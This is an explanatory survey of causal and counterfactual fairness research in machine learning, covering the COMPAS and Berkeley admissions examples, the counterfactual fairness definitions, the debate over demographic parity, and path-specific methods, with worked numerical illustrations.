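# Causal and counterfactual fairness in the FAT/ML and FAT* research community

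## Why fairness researchers turned to causal models, up to 2017

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether a computer's predictions about people discriminate, and of how to build predictors that do not. Proponents of one approach, causal fairness, hold that statistics alone cannot show whether a prediction discriminates. They argue that one must also model how a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions are not supposed to discriminate, affects other facts in the data, such as where people live, what they studied and whether the police have arrested them. Two papers set out the approach in 2017. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) called a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla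 and colleagues (2017) instead asked which causal paths from a protected attribute to a prediction are acceptable.

Much of the later argument took place in one research community. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas (2014) organized the first workshop on *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, or FAT/ML, on 12 December 2014 at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The fifth workshop (FAT/ML, 2018) met in Stockholm in July 2018. By then the series had led to a separate conference, FAT*, which first met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University. According to the conference, it affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and changed its name to ACM FAccT right after the 2020 meeting.

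The founding causal papers appeared at other conferences, the two above at NIPS in 2017 and others at AAAI, a general AI conference, in 2018. The programme for the first FAT*, in 2018, has no paper whose subject is a causal definition of fairness. The closest is *Interventions over Predictions*, a paper on risk assessment by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues. Causal work arrived in 2019, with a paper by David Madras and colleagues on learning causal models from biased data and one by Bruce Glymour and Jonathan Herington on the causal foundations of fairness measures. The 2020 programme includes Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann's *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, which questions whether sex can be a cause in such models.

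### The statistical criteria and their conflict

By 2016 researchers had several tests for discrimination. In the usual notation, A is the protected attribute, Y the actual outcome, such as whether a person defaults on a loan, and Ŷ the *predictor*, the output of the learned model. The simplest rule is to leave A out of the model's inputs, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness. This does little when other inputs carry the same information, as a home address often does for race.

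*Demographic parity* requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

*Equalized odds*, which Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′, Y = y)

*Calibration* turns this round. Among people who receive the same prediction, the outcome should be equally common in each group:

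P(Y = y | A = a, Ŷ = y) = P(Y = y | A = a′, Ŷ = y)

Equalized odds and calibration conflict, though they look similar. The conflict became public over COMPAS, a score that Northpointe sold for predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the news organization ProPublica showed that the score violated equalized odds and accused the company of racial discrimination, while Northpointe replied that the score satisfied calibration.

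An invented example shows why both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose that in each of two groups, a predictor flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who will not, so it satisfies equalized odds. If 50 of every 100 people in the first group reoffend, the predictor flags 40 of them and 10 others, so 80% of its flags are correct. If 20 of every 100 in the second group reoffend, it flags 16 of them and 16 others, so half of its flags are correct. Calibration fails because these shares differ, and demographic parity fails because the predictor flags 50 of every 100 people in the first group and 32 in the second. The share of correct flags is tp / (tp + f(1 − p)), where p is the group's base rate, t the share of reoffenders flagged and f the share of non-reoffenders flagged. Even when t and f are equal across groups, this share changes with p unless f is zero. Jon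 Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy equalized odds and calibration together unless the base rates match.

This arithmetic does not depend on why the base rates differ, and that is roughly the question the causal researchers took up. If the police are quicker to find parole violations among a minority, the recorded outcome Y already contains that bias. Loftus and colleagues point out that a predictor can satisfy either equalized odds or calibration and still preserve it. Demographic parity does not rely on Y, but it can require treating otherwise very similar people differently, which the law prohibits in some cases.

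All three are *observational criteria*, meaning they depend only on the joint statistics of attribute, features, outcome and predictor. They therefore can't distinguish between two situations with the same statistics, even if one seems plainly worse. Kilbertus and colleagues formalized this limit as a theorem. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had earlier proposed an alternative, individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar people. But this requires a measure of similarity, so the hard question becomes how to choose that measure.

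### The Berkeley admissions case

The standard illustration is much older than machine learning. In the autumn of 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. With 12,763 applicants, chance is a very poor explanation for a gap that size. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the figures in *Science* in 1975 and found that the gap all but vanished within departments, which made the actual decisions. The six largest, as given in University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page based on a statistics textbook, looked like this:

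| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six departments and slightly lower rates in two. Their overall rate was lower because of where they applied. About half the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. The University of Pennsylvania page shows that the overall rates would be 39% for men and 43% for women if both sexes had the same distribution of applications and each department's admission rates stayed the same. Nearly all of that four-point difference comes from department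 A, so it is weak evidence of a general bias against men.

The table does not show whether the right comparison is 45% against 30% or 39% against 43%, but a *causal graph* at least makes the disagreement explicit. A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects, with no loops. For Berkeley, arrows run from sex to department choice, from department choice to admission, and directly from sex to admission. Department choice is a *mediator*, a variable through which one variable affects another. The overall gap mixes the direct path with the path through department choice, whereas the comparison within departments is meant to isolate the direct path. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, held that the direct effect of sex on admission is what matters for a charge of discrimination by the university.

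That reading depends on a moral assumption and a factual one. The moral assumption is that the path through department choice is fair. Bickel and his co-authors had reservations about this. They wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields, and they placed that unfairness earlier in women's lives, outside the admissions committees. The factual assumption is that men and women who applied to the same department were similarly qualified, which cannot be checked because the data don't include qualifications. If the few women who applied to male-dominated departments were better prepared than the male applicants, equal admission rates could themselves be a sign of discrimination. A graph that included qualifications would lead to a different analysis, and the 1973 figures are not enough to determine which graph is correct.

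### Observing, intervening and asking "what if"

A *structural causal model* adds equations to the graph. Each equation fixes one variable from its direct causes and from unobserved background variables, written U, which stand for everything the model leaves out. With A for sex, D for department and R for the admission decision, the Berkeley graph becomes:

A = U_A

D = f_D(A, U_D)

R = f_R(A, D, U_R)

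As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is one open department and one selective one, and U_D and U_R are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Men apply to the open department if their U_D is below 0.5, women only if it is below 0.1, and everyone else applies to the selective one. The open department admits anyone whose U_R is below 0.6, and the selective one admits anyone whose U_R is below 0.25. Sex does not appear in the admission rule, so there is no direct arrow from sex to admission, but 42.5% of men and 28.5% of women get in, a gap much like the real one.

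Those two percentages are observations. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and replaces its equation, which Pearl writes as do(A = a). In this model, intervening on sex gives the same percentages as observing it, because nothing in the model causes sex. In real life, intervening on department may well give a different result from observing it. Berkeley's department A admitted 82% of the women who applied, but it might not have admitted 82% of *all* women had someone sent them there, since the 108 who chose it may have been unusually strong candidates.

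Loftus and colleagues show the same thing with a linear model in which a variable X and an outcome share a common cause, Z. If every coefficient is 1 and the background terms are independent standard normal variables, people whose X is one unit higher have an outcome 1.5 units higher on average. Intervening to raise X by one unit raises the outcome by only 1. The other half unit comes from Z, which tends to be high when X is high.

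A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened to a particular individual if a variable had taken another value. For example, we could ask whether a woman in the invented model who was rejected by the selective department would have been admitted if she had been a man. Kusner and colleagues, following Pearl, give three steps for calculating the answer.

1. *Abduction*: infer the background variables from what happened. Her choice of department means that her U_D is at least 0.1, and her rejection means that her U_R is at least 0.25.
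2. *Action*: replace the equation for sex with A = man and leave everything else alone.
3. *Prediction*: recompute the rest. With her U_D somewhere between 0.1 and 1, the chance that she would now choose the open department is 0.4/0.9, or 44%. Once there, she gets in if her U_R is below 0.6, which has a chance of 0.35/0.75, or 47%. In the selective department she fails as before. Multiplied together, the chance of admission is about 21%.

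This is half the 42.5% rate for men in general, because her rejection is evidence about her U_R. If one changes her sex but holds her department fixed, the chance drops to zero. So the counterfactual answer for the same woman depends on whether the path through department choice is included.

Such answers rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with any data. Suppose the open department admits people whose U_R is *above* 0.4, as if it valued the opposite qualities from the selective one. It still takes 60% of applicants. All the observed data stay the same, and so would the result of any experiment that assigned applicants to departments at random, yet the woman's chance of admission as a man rises from 21% to 36%. Loftus and colleagues make the general point that models can give the same effect for every intervention and still give different counterfactuals. They accept untestable assumptions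 because they see no other way to say anything substantial about fairness to an individual, as opposed to the average over a group.

### Causal work before 2017

Kusner and colleagues' description of their paper as the "first explicitly causal approach to address fairness" is too strong if taken literally. Pearl had already given a causal analysis of alleged discrimination at Berkeley, and Kilbertus and colleagues trace the later work on separate causal paths back to it. A textbook by Pearl and co-authors also has an example, which Kusner and colleagues discuss, of computing the probability that a past decision would have gone the other way had the protected attribute been different.

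Simon DeDeo wrote *Wrong side of the tracks*, on big data and protected categories, in December 2014, the month of the first FAT/ML workshop. Kusner and colleagues cite it for the view that work on fairness has to deal properly with causality. Other researchers used causal methods to search existing data sets for discrimination. Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu published two such papers in 2016, one using causal networks and the other a causal version of situation testing, which compares how similar people from different groups fare. *FairMod* (2018), a later paper on discrimination-aware prediction, cites both.

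The claim that Kusner and colleagues were first is easier to defend if it covers only learned predictors. They stated a counterfactual condition that a predictor must meet for each individual, and gave a procedure for training one that meets it. Most of the earlier work examined past decisions or existing data.

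## Counterfactual fairness, 2017 to 2026

The three-step calculation for the rejected Berkeley applicant gives her chance of admission as a man. Kusner and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a condition that a predictor has to meet for everyone. A predictor Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person with attribute a and other features x,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

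for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. The subscript A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ in the causal model and recalculating whatever depends on it, including the person's other features. Both sides are conditional on the person's actual features and group, so the comparison is between one individual and the same individual in another group.

Kusner and colleagues' condition covers every causal path from A to the prediction, though a variant exempts paths that the modeller considers fair. They reject the simpler requirement that intervening on A leave the average prediction unchanged, because a predictor could meet it while strongly favouring half the population and strongly disadvantaging the other half.

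A short lemma shows that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A, which are variables that no chain of arrows from A leads to. Changing A in the model doesn't change these inputs, so the prediction stays the same. The background variables U are always non-descendants. A counterfactually fair predictor can also use variables that A affects, if the effects cancel.

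### The red car

The paper's best-known example is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents and can observe the color of a car but not how aggressive its driver is. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

With invented numbers, let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let U be aggression, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

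X = 2A + U

Y = 3U

where X is the preference for red cars and Y is accident risk relative to the average. If the insurer leaves race out and regresses Y on X alone, the slope is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 3/2, and the predictor is 1.5X − 1.5. If it uses both variables, it gets 3X − 6A. For a person with A = 1 and U = 1, whose true risk is 3, the predictions are:

| Predictor | In fact (A = 1, X = 3) | Counterfactually (A = 0, X = 1) |
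|---|---|---|
| 1.5X − 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3X − 6A | 3 | 3 |

Leaving race out of a predictor can create unfairness in a world that had none. Here, the predictor without race is unfair, and it also gives the A = 1 group an average risk of 1.5 and the other group −1.5, when the true average is 0 in both. The predictor with race is fair because 3X − 6A equals 3U, so the insurer has in effect subtracted the part of the red-car preference that comes from race.

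Including the attribute does not always make a predictor counterfactually fair, however. In a second example, X is a person's neighbourhood and Y is an arrest record, and the neighbourhood affects arrests because the police patrol some areas more heavily. If we add this effect to the numbers above, so that Y = 3U + X, the regression on both variables gives 4X − 6A. For the same person, this predicts 6 with their actual race and 4 with the counterfactual one. A fair predictor here has to rely on U, and the most accurate one is 4U + 1, which gives 5 in both cases. By design, it predicts the recorded outcome less accurately than the regression does, because part of that outcome is an effect of race.

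### Three levels of assumption and the law school test

Nobody observes U in practice. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a predictor without observing it, each with stronger assumptions than the one before. At Level 1, the modeller uses only observed features that A does not affect. This requires little causal knowledge, but if A is race or sex there may be no such features. At Level 2, the modeller adds hidden variables that influence the observed ones with some randomness, and estimates the likely values of the hidden variables for each person. At Level 3, the modeller gives each feature a definite equation, usually a function of its causes plus an error term, then calculates the error term exactly and uses it as an input, as the insurer does with X − 2A.

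They used levels 2 and 3 to predict first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They considered level 1 unusable because they believed that race and sex affect both earlier college grades and scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam. For level 2 they assumed that a hidden variable, "knowledge", is independent of race and sex and influences college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. For level 3 they predicted college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, subtracted these predictions from the real values, and used the differences as inputs. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) on the held-out fifth of the data.

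| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, level 3 | Error terms | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5% to 6% larger than the full predictor's. It isn't obvious how much of this is a real loss of accuracy, because the test measures error against recorded first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues believe are also biased.

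To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed their level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data, and simulated students first with their actual race and sex and then with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full predictor's output and, somewhat less, the unaware predictor's. Changing sex had little effect on either, because in the fitted model sex hardly affects college grades or exam scores. A predictor that uses only the model's "knowledge" variable would pass automatically, so the check can show that the two ordinary predictors are unfair if the model is right, but it gives no evidence that the model is right. Kusner and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that researchers usually assess causal inference by simulation, with the assumptions taken as correct.

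Later researchers have also been unable to measure counterfactual fairness directly, because nobody can observe what a person's features would have been in another group. The experiments in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) therefore use individual fairness as an approximation.

### Rival models and hidden causes

More data would not fully solve this, because rival equations can fit every observation and experiment equally well, as in the invented Berkeley model. Kusner and colleagues call the untested parts of a model conjectures, to be revised if new measurements contradict them. A critic could reasonably ask why a bank or court should rely on them.

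In *When Worlds Collide*, a companion paper at NIPS in 2017, Russell, Kusner and colleagues offered a partial answer, which is to make a predictor fair under several rival models at once. Requiring exact fairness under every model can rule out all predictors except constants. Suppose one expert thinks that race raises the red-car variable by 2, and another thinks that it raises it by only 1 and that the rest of the difference between groups has some other source. A fair linear predictor must be a constant plus a multiple of X − 2A under the first expert's model, and a constant plus a multiple of X − A under the second's. Only a constant satisfies both. With enough rival models, the same is true of nonlinear predictors.

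Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small difference. Under each model, the predictions for the actual and the counterfactual person may differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(|f(X_{A←a}, a) − f(X_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ

Training penalises the predictor under each model when the difference exceeds ε. The modeller then chooses the smallest weight on these penalties that achieves the required fairness. In the paper's tests, this meant keeping the difference within ε for 95% of people under both models. The paper also considers averaging over the models, but an average can hide a large violation under one of them.

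On the law school data, with level 2 and level 3 as the competing models, error rose as ε decreased. For the data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, the two competing models differed in some of their arrows. The approximately fair classifiers predicted reoffending clearly better than a constant guess, even at strict settings, and their accuracy approached that of an unconstrained classifier as ε increased.

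This helps when experts disagree and one of them is right. It doesn't protect against a mistake that all the models share. Both law school models, for example, assume that race and grades have no common cause. A NIPS reviewer also asked where the candidate models would come from, since researchers who don't know the true model often have only observational data.

*Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019), presented at FAT*, addresses how to choose a treatment, such as a medicine or a police patrol, from records of past treatments. Its model treats the protected attribute as a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables, because it may have influenced both who received the treatment and the outcome. The other confounders are hidden and left unnamed, and a neural network estimates them from observed features that serve as noisy proxies.

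To measure accuracy, they built a dataset with known counterfactuals from a US trial of child care and home visits for premature infants of low birth weight. They used the mother's race as the sensitive attribute, hid birth weight from the models, and simulated the outcome for every combination of race and treatment. Over 500 runs, their best model's error in estimating the effect of race on the outcome averaged 2.78, compared with 3.04 for a similar network that received race as an ordinary feature. When they also removed the two best proxies for birth weight, the errors rose to 3.95 and 4.19, respectively. The two models had nearly equal errors in estimating the effect of the treatment.

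The improvement of about 9% is modest, and the simulation had the structure that Madras and colleagues' model assumes, with race influencing both treatment and outcome. Their method also requires at least one measured proxy for every hidden confounder. If a confounder has no proxy, the estimates may be wrong, and the error may not be detectable from the data.

### The argument over demographic parity

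Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, a simple statistical test, which would make all this machinery unnecessary. The red car example illustrates half of their argument. Its fair predictor is 3U, and U has the same distribution in both groups, so the predictions do too. The same holds for any fair predictor that uses only background variables independent of A.

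Any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be converted into a counterfactually fair one by treating its output as the hidden variable U in a causal model. A new predictor that returns U is counterfactually fair because changing the protected attribute A does not change U in this model.

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on the law school data. Two simple algorithms, which adjust a prediction according to the person's standing within their own group, had errors of 0.919 and 0.921. Rosenblatt and Witter's version of level 2 had an error of 0.936. Their version of level 3 had a lower error, 0.908, but the distributions of its predictions clearly differed across groups. They prefer the simple algorithms partly because these preserve the order of people within each group, while the causal methods changed that order a great deal.

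Ricardo Silva, one of the four people who wrote the original definition, replied. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the first half in the special case where the predictor's inputs are independent of A, but not for predictors with other inputs or for the versions that exempt some paths. He rejects the second half with a counterexample. Suppose scores are normally distributed in each group, and the predictor is the number of standard deviations by which a person's score exceeds their group's average:

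Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

This satisfies demographic parity. For someone one standard deviation above average, the prediction they would get in the other group has mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the scores the same person would get in the two groups. If ρ is 1, this counterfactual prediction is the same as the actual one, and if ρ is 0, it is no better than a random draw from the other group. ρ cannot be determined from data, since nobody ever has a score in both groups. Some methods remove the uncertainty by assumption. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024), for instance, relies on an invertible model, in which each person has exactly one possible counterfactual value.

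Silva thinks Rosenblatt and Witter's proof mistakenly treats a number that the predictor computes as if it were a cause in the world. That seems right. The definition of counterfactual fairness takes as given a causal model that is supposed to describe how people's features came about. If one can choose the model afterwards to suit the predictor, the condition rules out very little. Rosenblatt and Witter partly concede this. They say that they build a model of their choice, and they cite an earlier result that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed. Silva also argues that the experiment's poor results don't count against the definition, because they come from a misspecified causal model.

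In a simple enough model, a predictor that violates demographic parity cannot be counterfactually fair. This is useful in practice because one can check parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this result for the Berkeley graph without confounding. It also notes the awkward consequence that the university's overall admissions gap would count as unfair even if every department had treated men and women alike.

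Counterfactual fairness can also be equivalent to statistical criteria other than demographic parity, depending on how the bias arose. Anthis and Veitch (2023) worked out three cases in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. If race affects whether the police detect a crime but not whether a person commits one, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. If the data contain only patients who had a lab test, and both illness and social class make testing more likely, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds. If a bank has data only on its customers, and both people's finances and the protected attribute affected whether they became customers, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration.

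These equivalences need strong assumptions. A must have no common cause with the other variables. Once A is known, only features that A does not affect may carry information about the outcome. This excludes cases where discrimination has actually changed someone's prospects, for example through worse schooling. Causal effects must also not cancel exactly. Silva's standardized score achieves parity through such a cancellation, so the two results don't contradict each other.

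Anthis and Veitch also tested the idea on census income data, to which they added a simulated attribute and simulated biases. With measurement error, the fair predictor was 77.0% accurate on the biased data, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary predictor. On data without the bias, the fair predictor was more accurate, at 82.0% compared with 80.3%. A fair predictor may therefore seem less accurate partly because it doesn't reproduce the bias in the data used to test it.

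### Methods of 2025 and 2026

The causal graph has always been the hardest input to supply. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the need to draw one by hand. They generated about 1.5 million random causal models, each with a protected attribute among its causes. From each model they drew a biased data set and a second set of outcomes with the attribute's outgoing arrows cut. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the second set of outcomes from the biased data. To use it on a new data set, the user only has to specify which column is the protected attribute.

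On the law school data and a census income data set, the average effect of the protected attribute on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01, and the model's accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained model. On 600 synthetic data sets, the effect was mostly between -0.2 and 0.2, and the effects furthest from zero came mainly from samples of fewer than 250 people.

FairPFN still relies on causal assumptions, which are built into its training data. It handles only one protected attribute, which must have two values and no causes of its own, and real data must resemble the random causal models used to generate the training data. When the attribute does have causes, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier, with no fairness correction. On the law school data, it reduced the influence of race but made predictions more strongly correlated with sex. Robertson and colleagues also still had to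 assume hand-drawn causal graphs to measure fairness on the real data.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) developed a correction for predictors of numerical outcomes, such as grades, in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They assume a hidden ability V and show that, in their model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same V. Their method ranks a student's predicted grade among students of the same gender and ability, then averages the predicted grades at that rank across genders. If the 70th percentile is 14 for girls of a certain ability and 16 for boys of the same ability, and the two groups are equally large, a girl or boy at that rank gets 15.

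The correction works on any trained predictor without retraining. The guaranteed bound on remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

The guarantee holds only if ability is independent of gender and a known formula recovers ability exactly from gender and observed features such as homework and class participation. Generali Lince and colleagues also change the counterfactual so that the student keeps the same ability but gets a fresh draw of everything else, such as stress or a distracting neighbour. This avoids the unknowable ρ in Silva's example, but it compares the student with other people of equal ability rather than with the same student differing only in gender.

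## Separating fair from unfair causal paths, 2017 to 2022

The basic form of counterfactual fairness treats every effect of a protected attribute as unfair, which is often too strict. A fitness test that fewer women than men pass may be reasonable for a construction job but not for an accounting job. Nabi and Shpitser (2017) use this example in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*. They and several other researchers tried to define discrimination by the causal paths along which an attribute affects a decision.

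### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues gave two definitions that start from opposite presumptions. The first treats every causal path from the protected attribute A to the predictor as suspect until someone justifies it. A *resolving variable* is one that A influences in a way the modeller accepts as non-discriminatory, such as department choice in Pearl's reading of the Berkeley case. A predictor exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if a directed path leads from A to it without passing through a resolving variable. The absence of unresolved discrimination is a causal criterion similar to demographic parity when there are no resolving variables, and to equalized odds when the true outcome Y is the only one.

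A *proxy* is a variable that A influences and that should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. Here the presumption is reversed, and only paths through a proxy are suspect. A predictor is free of *proxy discrimination* if setting the proxy P to different values leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

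Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on proxies because nobody can assign race or sex in an experiment, and it is hard to say what assigning them would mean for an individual. Experimenters can easily change a proxy such as the name on a résumé, and have done so to test employers. But the fairness condition covers only the proxies that someone has thought to list.

In a linear model, the repair is simple. Suppose A affects both P and a feature X, P also affects X, and the predictor uses P and X:

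X = aA + bP + noise

Ŷ = wP + vX

Setting P to p and substituting for X gives

Ŷ = (w + vb)p + v(aA + noise)

The proxy's influence disappears when w = −vb. If b = 2 and v = 1, the predictor is X − 2P. Raising P by one unit raises X by two, and the −2P term cancels that increase. Leaving P out of the predictor would not work, because X already contains 2P. The term aA remains, so the two groups may still receive different predictions on average, which this definition allows.

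The coefficient b must be the causal effect of P on X, not the slope from an ordinary regression, which also includes the influence of their common cause A. Suppose a = 1, b = 2, and P = A + noise, where A and the noise each have variance 1. The regression slope is then 2.5, so the predictor X − 2.5P overcorrects and falls by half a point for every unit increase in P.

Removing unresolved discrimination by the same method generally requires A as an input. Without A, the modeller may have to drop X, which also removes any acceptable influence that reached X through a resolving variable.

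### Two worlds with the same statistics

Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no observational criterion can in general detect unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two scenarios from Hardt, Price and Srebro and supplies equations for them. In both scenarios, A and Y are each either 1 or −1, and half the population has A = 1.

In one world, A affects a feature X₁, and X₁ determines the chance of a good outcome (Y = 1), which is 1/(1 + e^(−2X₁)). A second feature, X₂, equals X₁ − A. In the other world, A affects Y directly, so that 88% of one group and 12% of the other have Y = 1. Y then affects X₂, which is normally distributed around Y with variance 1, and X₁ equals A + X₂.

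In the second world, X₁ is therefore centred on 2 for 88% of the group with A = 1 and on 0 for the rest. Kilbertus and colleagues give X₁ exactly this mixture in the first world, and do the same for the other group. The chance of a good outcome given X₁ is then the same in both worlds, as is every other statistic.

Suppose X₁ is a resolving variable. In the first world, the best predictor is X₁, so every path from A to the prediction passes through a resolving variable. In the second world, the best predictor is A + X₂, which uses group membership directly. The two predictors give identical scores, but only the second exhibits unresolved discrimination. This result depends on which variables one draws as inputs to the predictor, since a predictor that used X₁ in the second world would give the same scores without an unresolved path.

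The example also depends on finely tuned equations. Methods for learning causal graphs from data usually assume that such tuning does not occur. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that it arises naturally when people design predictors, as in X − 2P, where the designer makes one effect cancel another.

### Path-specific effects

Kilbertus and colleagues thought that judging every path separately would be tedious and that labelling variables would cover most cases. Other researchers judged paths individually using *path-specific effects*, the parts of a cause's effect that travel along chosen paths. To calculate such an effect, they set the cause, A, to one value along those paths and to a baseline value along all the others.

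In the invented Berkeley model, half the men and a tenth of the women apply to the open department. Suppose the departments also favour men, with the open one admitting 60% of men and 50% of women, and the selective one admitting 25% of men and 20% of women. Overall, 42.5% of men and 23% of women get in. If the committees treated women as men but women still applied where they do now, 28.5% of women would get in. So 5.5 points of the 19.5-point gap come from the direct path and 14 come from department choice.

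Changing department choice first, however, raises the women's rate to 35%, so department choice accounts for 12 points and the direct path for 7.5. The split depends on the order because the committees' bias is larger in one department than in the other.

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along paths considered unacceptable. They cite a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or religion and everything else had been the same. They read this as a question about the direct effect.

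Their method fits a statistical model to the data as closely as possible while keeping the estimated unfair effect within chosen bounds. They tested it on the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute, predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They treated the direct path from race to reoffending as unfair and the path through prior convictions as fair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 through the direct path. When they required this ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Removing race from the model instead gave an accuracy of 64.0%.

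They also estimated a ratio of 2.1 for the COMPAS score and called the score severely discriminatory. This estimate is weaker evidence because they lacked Northpointe's formula and some of its inputs. "Direct" also means only that the effect doesn't pass through prior convictions, so it includes any effect race has through housing, schooling or income.

### Correcting variables instead of dropping them

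A model fitted to a fairer world is hard to apply to real people, because their features come from the unfair one. Nabi and Shpitser average over the affected features, which discards the information they carry about the individual. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, corrects the features instead. She defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Kusner and colleagues use a similar idea in their variant with exempt paths.

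As an invented example, suppose a company predicts job ratings Y from work experience M and a test score L, with A = 1 for women and 0 for men:

M = −2A + U_M

L = A + M + U_L

Y = −A + M + L

The company considers women's lower experience and the direct penalty in ratings unfair, but accepts the direct effect of sex on the test score. For a woman with M = 1 and L = 4, the equations give U_M = 3 and U_L = 2, and the ordinary prediction is 4. Chiappa's method changes her experience to 3, recalculates her test score as 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, and removes the direct penalty. Her prediction is then 9.

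Following Chiappa's comparison of the methods, the fair predictions for women in this model would be:

| Method | Prediction | For this woman |
|---|---|---|
| Nabi and Shpitser, with the unfair coefficients set to zero | A | 1 |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | A + U_L | 3 |
| Chiappa | A + 2U_M + U_L | 9 |

The first method gives every woman the same prediction. The second uses what is distinctive about each woman's test score but ignores her experience, and the third uses both.

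If the equations are wrong, the estimated background terms may still differ by sex. Chiappa therefore trained a neural network with a penalty for such differences. She tested it on census records of 48,842 people, predicting whether each person's income exceeded $50,000. She treated both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. Accuracy fell from 82.7% without correction to about 78% with a penalty large enough to make the background terms look similar for men and women.

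Nabi and Shpitser's method reached 73.4% accuracy when Chiappa ran it on the same data. Loosening the bound until it had essentially no effect raised accuracy only to 73.8%, so nearly all of the lost accuracy came from averaging over people's features. The accuracy figure for Chiappa's own method is less definite than it looks, because she judged fairness by comparing histograms, and the method's accuracy ranged from 81.2% to 73.4% depending on the penalty.

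### Disparities without a causal path

Groups can also differ because the protected attribute and the outcome share a common cause. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) describes a company that hires only on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers are hired less often, although religion has no effect on hiring. The usual measures of direct, indirect and total effects are all about zero, so none explains the gap.

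Zhang and Bareinboim call this part of a disparity spurious, and show that any observed gap satisfies

disparity = spurious effect + indirect effect − direct effect of the reverse change

The last term measures what the disadvantaged group would gain along the direct path if its attribute changed to that of the advantaged group. Because the indirect and direct effects are measured from opposite starting points, the parts add up even when their sizes depend on the order in which they are measured, as in the Berkeley example.

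In one simulation, a disparity of 0.352 consisted of 0.231 from spurious paths, 0.046 from indirect paths and 0.075 from the direct path, so eliminating direct discrimination would have left a gap of 0.277. In another, the disparity was only 0.009 because direct and indirect effects of about 0.8 each cancelled out. A decision rule can therefore come very close to demographic parity and still depend heavily on the protected attribute.

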